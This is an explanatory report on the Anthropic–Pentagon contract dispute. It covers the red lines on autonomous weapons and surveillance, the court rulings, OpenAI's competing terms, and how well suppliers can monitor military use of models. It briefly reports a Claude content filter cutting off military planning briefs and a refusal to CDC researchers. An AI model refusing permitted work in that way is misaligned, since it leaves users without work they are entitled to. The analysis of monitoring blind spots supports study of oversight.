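US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work had fewer limits than the policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

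Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained both exceptions in public. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". That description covers a drone that searches a square of farmland on its own, but not one with terminal guidance, since Amodei calls partially autonomous weapons vital to defending democracy. The description is less clear about a weapon that picks its own targets while a supervisor can stop it. The Pentagon's directive counts that weapon as autonomous, but the supervisor is not "entirely" out of the loop.

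Amodei's objection to surveillance covered only mass monitoring at home, and he supported lawful foreign intelligence. He pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a picture of each person's life for the whole population at once. Analysts could always have done this for a few people, but the labour involved protected everyone else, as it had protected low-ranking men in Gaza.

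### The demand for any lawful use

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

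The two positions differed more than they may seem to, because Anthropic's clause banned fully autonomous weapons and the law did not. Directive 3000.09 prohibits no particular weapon, so a fully autonomous weapon that passed the directive's reviews could well be a lawful use. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Lin, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the threats contradicted each other, since they treated the company as a danger and its product as essential. He said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the demand.

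On the 27th, the day before the air war against Iran began, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also forbade military contractors to do any business with it, an order the government later conceded had no basis in statute. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase Claude out.

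Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, told Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." Two days before that email, he had described Anthropic in a memo as an unacceptable threat to national security. Lin found the email and the memo hard to reconcile.

### One designation struck down and one upheld

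Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed challenges in two courts. The first law concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin provisionally blocked the designation under that law in March and struck it down on 27 August. She held that open bargaining over contract terms is not sabotage, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

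The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), reports that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable and treated Anthropic's intentions as irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that this law, too, requires malice.

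The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a possible operation would violate its terms. Both incidents look less alarming in Lin's account. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The other incident appears to be an Anthropic executive's remark to a Pentagon software supplier questioning a use of Claude. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

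The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its contracts, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion as binding. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The request was still pending two days later. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant it because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

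### Venezuela and Iran

Amodei's statement lists ways the military was already using Claude, including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. It doesn't mention targeting. But his exception covers only weapons that both select and engage targets with no human in the loop, so a model could rank buildings for attack as long as a person approved each strike.

Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that they also used it in the Iran war, after the talks had collapsed. Claude's role in Venezuela is unclear. In Iran, it was available inside Maven, where it could rank targets.

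Neither report describes a breach, even if both are accurate. There is no public evidence that a machine chose and attacked anyone by itself in either operation, and the phase-out period let the Pentagon keep using Claude in Iran. Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to play a large role in a war, including in work where a hurried officer might approve whatever the model ranked first.

Michael described much stricter terms. He told CNBC on 20 November that they barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". His description fits poorly with Amodei's list and with Lin's finding that only two restrictions remained in dispute. He may have meant earlier terms that Anthropic had already offered to drop.

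### Who should set the limits

Trump and Hegseth argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the armed forces fight, and that technology executives have no mandate to do so. This is a serious argument, because if every maker of engines, maps and software attached its own ethical code, a commander would have to follow many private codes as well as the law of war. People who like Anthropic's conditions might also strongly object to those of another supplier.

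Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. Michael called this control an "operational veto" in his memo. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Nobody could run a missile defence that way, but the call would have been for permission to do something the contract otherwise prohibited, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

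The contract also could not make Claude stop working during a battle. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The appeals court relied partly on how Anthropic trains Claude, since training could limit what the model will do. That worry has some basis, because a content filter on one Claude model cut off military planning briefs in the mission-analysis tests described earlier. But other companies' models can also refuse tasks, and removing a contract clause doesn't change how a model was trained. The Pentagon can check for refusals in the tests it already runs before deploying each new model.

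Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that in the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic's case starts from the same premise. Amodei wrote that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and said the Pentagon had declined his offer of joint research to improve them. If unpredictability is a reason not to trust a model in a headquarters, it is a stronger reason not to let the model choose whom to kill.

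The Pentagon could fairly reply that it wants the right to make that judgment after its own tests, and that it might well decide against such a weapon. The reliability argument is also temporary, because better models would weaken it. Amodei accepts this and says fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence.

Amodei's argument about surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because the law was written when nobody could process so much data. But it would have a company withhold something that Congress has so far allowed, and the proper remedy is a new law. Until Congress passes one, a company may decline to sell and the government may buy from somebody else. Amodei offered to help with the transition, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. Switching is harder when a contractor's product has Claude built into it. The Pentagon argued in court that ordinary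 purchasing rules could not deal with this, though Lin observed that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

A few hours after the ban, OpenAI and the Pentagon announced an agreement in principle, as Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts. OpenAI has published part of the agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
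|---|---|---|
| General rule | Military usage policy with fewer limits than the commercial one | "All lawful purposes" |
| Weapons | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | No use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance |
| Other limits kept | None in the final dispute | No "high-stakes automated decisions" |
| Supplier's means of checking | None once the model is deployed | Monitoring software and OpenAI staff |

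OpenAI's and Anthropic's red lines on weapons and surveillance are nearly identical, yet the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's and punished Anthropic over its own. One explanation is that OpenAI also accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause, which the Pentagon may believe prevails if it conflicts with a red line. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", but his view may be biased because Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI.

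OpenAI's main technical safeguard is that its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. That should keep them out of a drone that has lost its radio link. It does not stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets and sending the coordinates to a launcher. Preventing that use depends on the contract and on monitoring.

OpenAI also states that its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the terms. drew337494 quotes this claim in *Perfectly Transparent* but is unsure about it. If the claim is correct, OpenAI's models remain subject to the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 even after the Pentagon replaces it. But that version requires only reviews and "appropriate" human judgment.

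Google and xAI do not appear to have published their terms with the Pentagon, so outsiders cannot tell whether they kept any red lines.

### What a supplier can see

OpenAI criticises other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies, and the criticism applies to Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change a deployed model or shut it down. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Amodei wrote that "to our knowledge" the two exceptions had never held the military back, but Anthropic had little means of checking this.

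Anthropic could have asked people who knew how its models were being used. But when one of its executives raised a question with a software supplier, Michael cited this as evidence of hostility. If the company can neither monitor that use nor ask about it, it will learn of a breach only from a leak.

OpenAI should be able to see more. Its monitoring includes classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories and could flag, for example, a request to pick a target and fire without approval. But they check only the model's inputs and outputs. If an officer asks for the 40 most important radar stations in a region and receives a list, the exchange looks the same whether the officer then spends an hour on each station or clicks "accept" 40 times in a row, because that step happens in another company's software after the model has finished.

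Better monitoring would not fix this, because both companies' red lines, like Directive 3000.09, concern weapons that act without a person. They do not prohibit nominal approval, so the officer's 40 clicks comply with them. OpenAI's third red line, on high-stakes automated decisions, might come closer to prohibiting it. But its example is a "social credit" system, and the Pentagon would surely say that a decision with a human signature is not automated.

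### Terms that could reach nominal approval

A supplier could require the kind of log that was missing after the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, and require it to also record how long each review took. Claude has no access to the approval screen, so the requirement would have to apply to the company that runs the platform, which for Maven is Palantir. The log could stay on classified computers. Logging takes few resources and doesn't slow an attack, but it is useful only if somebody reads the log.

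The contract might change what officers do by requiring a minimum review, with the approval button locked until an officer has opened the underlying evidence and ten minutes have passed. At the Iran campaign's average of 340 targets a day, this would take about 57 hours of work each day, or five officers on twelve-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would have needed 14 officers. Ten minutes is too long when the target is a missile launcher that may leave in 15, so commanders would need the power to waive the wait and record why. An officer can also spend the ten minutes doing something else.

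The Pentagon would probably resist this term most, because Michael's memo objected to any terms that "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". The supplier could answer that the law already requires the military to do everything feasible to verify a target, and that nobody would have to call the company for permission.

The contract could also require people from outside the command, with security clearances, to audit a random sample of approved targets. If one approval in 20 rested only on the model's output, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. At two hours per file, the audit would take one person three weeks. The supplier could receive only the share of approvals that failed, so it would not need to see any secrets, and the Pentagon's inspector general could hold the other audit records.

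Each of these terms also needs a consequence for breaking it. Cutting off the model during a war would create the danger the Pentagon fears, and Anthropic could not do it anyway. A supplier could more realistically refuse to provide the next version until the failures stopped, but that threat is weak if a competitor will supply a model without such terms. Congress could solve this problem by imposing the same duties on every supplier and on the Pentagon. The Senate committee's draft would do part of this by requiring records of target selection.
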